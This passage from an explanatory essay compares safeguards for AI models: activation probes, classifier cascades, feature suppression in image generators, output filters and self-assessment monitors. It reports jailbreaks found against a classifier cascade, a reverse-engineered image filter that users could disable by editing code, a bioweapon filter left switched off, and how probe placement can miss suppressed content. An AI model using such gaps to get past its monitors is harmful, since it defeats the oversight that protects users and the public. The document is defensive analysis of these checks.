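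However, bounty hunters aren't the strongest attackers. They found no attack on the two-stage cascade that matched an unguarded model on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. Automation may soon make hours of human work a poor measure of how hard attackers have tried. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of building an internal method that finds at least as much as all its bounty participants combined. The company declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers since April.

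### Reading activations without editing them

The probe in the newest design is a compromise between a classifier and a feature control. It reads the model's activations, as an SAE does, but changes nothing. At each token it computes

$$p_t = \text{logistic}(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at token $t$, and the logistic function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers learn $w$ and $b$ from exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. During training they average the weighted sum over 16 tokens before applying the function, so that one odd token doesn't condemn a whole reply. They also give more weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. Without this, training would penalise the probe for treating the innocent opening of a harmful reply as innocent.

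If the final probe gives an exchange a low score, the system sends the reply without further classifier checks. If the score is high, a fine-tuned language model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In the month of live traffic, about 5.5% of exchanges went to this second stage.

A probe needs very little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* notes that a monitor as capable as the model it guards could double the running cost. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, the probe missed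 about 1.4% of attacks, slightly more than the separate classifier did. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions. Recorded attacks are easier to stop than attackers who can respond to the defence. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

Probes and feature suppression may use the same activations, but companies that use them are promising different things. A company that runs a probe promises to withhold a reply whenever the probe's score is too high. This requires only a signal that accompanies forbidden content, such as a direction that tends to be active alongside nudity, even if it plays no part in producing it. A company that suppresses a feature promises to change how the model computes the picture, which works only if the feature is one of the causes of the forbidden content and the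 model has no other way to produce it. Detection is easier, which probably explains much of why probes have reached production on such a large service while feature suppression remains mostly in research papers.

Errors by probes and by suppression also affect users differently. When a probe raises a false alarm, the user gets a refusal, which is annoying but visible. When suppression acts on a permitted picture, the user gets a slightly wrong picture and may never know why.

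A company can use both, but the probe's position matters. In the earlier example with three-number activations, the nudity readout was 3.1 before suppression and 1.1 afterwards, and the model drew a nude figure whenever the readout was above 1. Suppose a probe with the same weights flags only readouts above 2, to avoid flagging permitted pictures. It catches this picture if it reads the activations before suppression, but misses it if it reads them afterwards, because the readout has fallen to 1.1. The model still draws the nude figure, since 1.1 is above 1.

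### Checks on finished pictures

Stable Diffusion was released in 2022 with an output classifier. The code turned each picture into a list of numbers, compared this with 17 stored concepts and blacked out the picture if any match was too close. The developers had published the concepts only as numbers. Later that year, Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered the filter in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* and found that it covered sexual content but ignored violence and gore. A short list of concepts evidently doesn't help an inspector unless someone explains what the entries mean. Users who ran the model themselves could also turn the filter off with a very small change to the code.

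Commercial services have improved a lot since then. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.5, only about one adversarial sexual prompt in 200 got a forbidden picture past the safeguards. But that figure covers the checks on prompts and pictures together, so how much the final check contributed is unknown. Every prompt was adversarial, so the test also didn't measure how many lawful pictures the safeguards block.

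False alarms can be frequent when the category is hard to detect. The best child detector in the data-filtering tests by Creţu and colleagues wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. At that setting, a live service would block more than a third of its pictures of landscapes and adults. The company could run the detector only on pictures that a nudity classifier had already flagged, as the cascade does, but it would then miss whatever the nudity classifier missed.

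### What deployers say they rely on

Goodfire builds tools for inspecting and steering models' features. Its steering service, Ember, let customers adjust a model's features. McGrath says in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that before releasing Ember, the company removed features for dangerous, explicit and malicious content from the service, and filtered both customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Removing those features stopped customers from turning them up but didn't suppress anything in the model, so this is weak evidence about whether suppression works. It does show that Goodfire, despite its commercial interest in feature control, didn't think it was enough to restrict which features customers could adjust.

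Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read activations are more urgently needed. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. One reason may be that the translations can get details wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that such a tool usually gets the theme of a text right but may, for instance, name a king the text doesn't mention.

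This caution is compatible with the classifier cascade, where 94.5% of exchanges pass on the probe's score alone, because the two kinds of monitor have very different jobs. The probe makes one yes-or-no decision on a narrow subject, with many labelled examples to learn from and a measured error rate. The translation tools describe whatever the model represents, and Lindsey wants them mainly for catching misbehaviour that nobody has labelled in advance. A feature control for nudity falls somewhere between these, because its subject is fairly narrow but its features come from a dictionary that the SAE learned without labels.

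Anthropic also has its Claude models review their own conversations. After each reply, the system prompts the model for a short safety assessment, which takes little compute because the model has just processed the text. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, report that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier classified as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another model, not human judges. A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking, but it's tolerable for ranking conversations for review. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as an additional layer and say it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. For the image company, a review of this kind would fit the provider's duty under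 the EU ban to correct misuse it observes.

### Classifiers and feature suppression on the four claims

An execution claim about a classifier can fail as easily as one about a feature control, and on a large scale. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received nothing that would have revealed the problem.

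Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them afterwards with a language model. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. A company whose feature suppression had been off for eleven months would want to run the same search. It would need a classifier and a log that isn't controlled by the same switch as the suppression.

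A classifier on prompts and outputs provides no evidence about the model's internal state. With a probe, an auditor who has access to the activations can check a modest claim about that state, that the probe's score stayed below the threshold at every token. This claim can be true even when the reply breaks the policy, as can the claim that suppressed features stayed at zero.

Classifiers have their greatest advantage in supporting claims about tested outputs, because a third party can test one on a fixed set of labelled pictures without running the generator. This matters most for child abuse material. An organisation that may lawfully hold known abuse images could measure how many of them a classifier catches without anyone generating a new one. The result would not be conclusive, because a classifier that recognises photographs may do worse on generated pictures. The set also has to stay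 secret, or providers will train on it. The company can also log every score, adjust the threshold, and use the stored scores to estimate how many more requests a stricter threshold would have blocked. With suppression, it has to generate the pictures again to see the effect of a new setting.

In the bounty on Anthropic's system, paid attackers made 198,000 attempts and had one high-risk success. No published test of feature suppression comes close to this. The result is good support for a narrow claim about resisting people who prompt a hosted language model for detailed weapons instructions on many points, but not for claims about nudity, uploaded photographs or attackers with better tools. The UK and US government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI have also red-teamed various versions of the system. SAE-based controls for image generators have so far been tested mostly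 by their own developers.

A classifier leaves all of the model's abilities intact. The provider of a hosted service can accept this as long as the classifier runs on every route to the model. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights can run the model without the classifier, just as they could run it without feature suppression.
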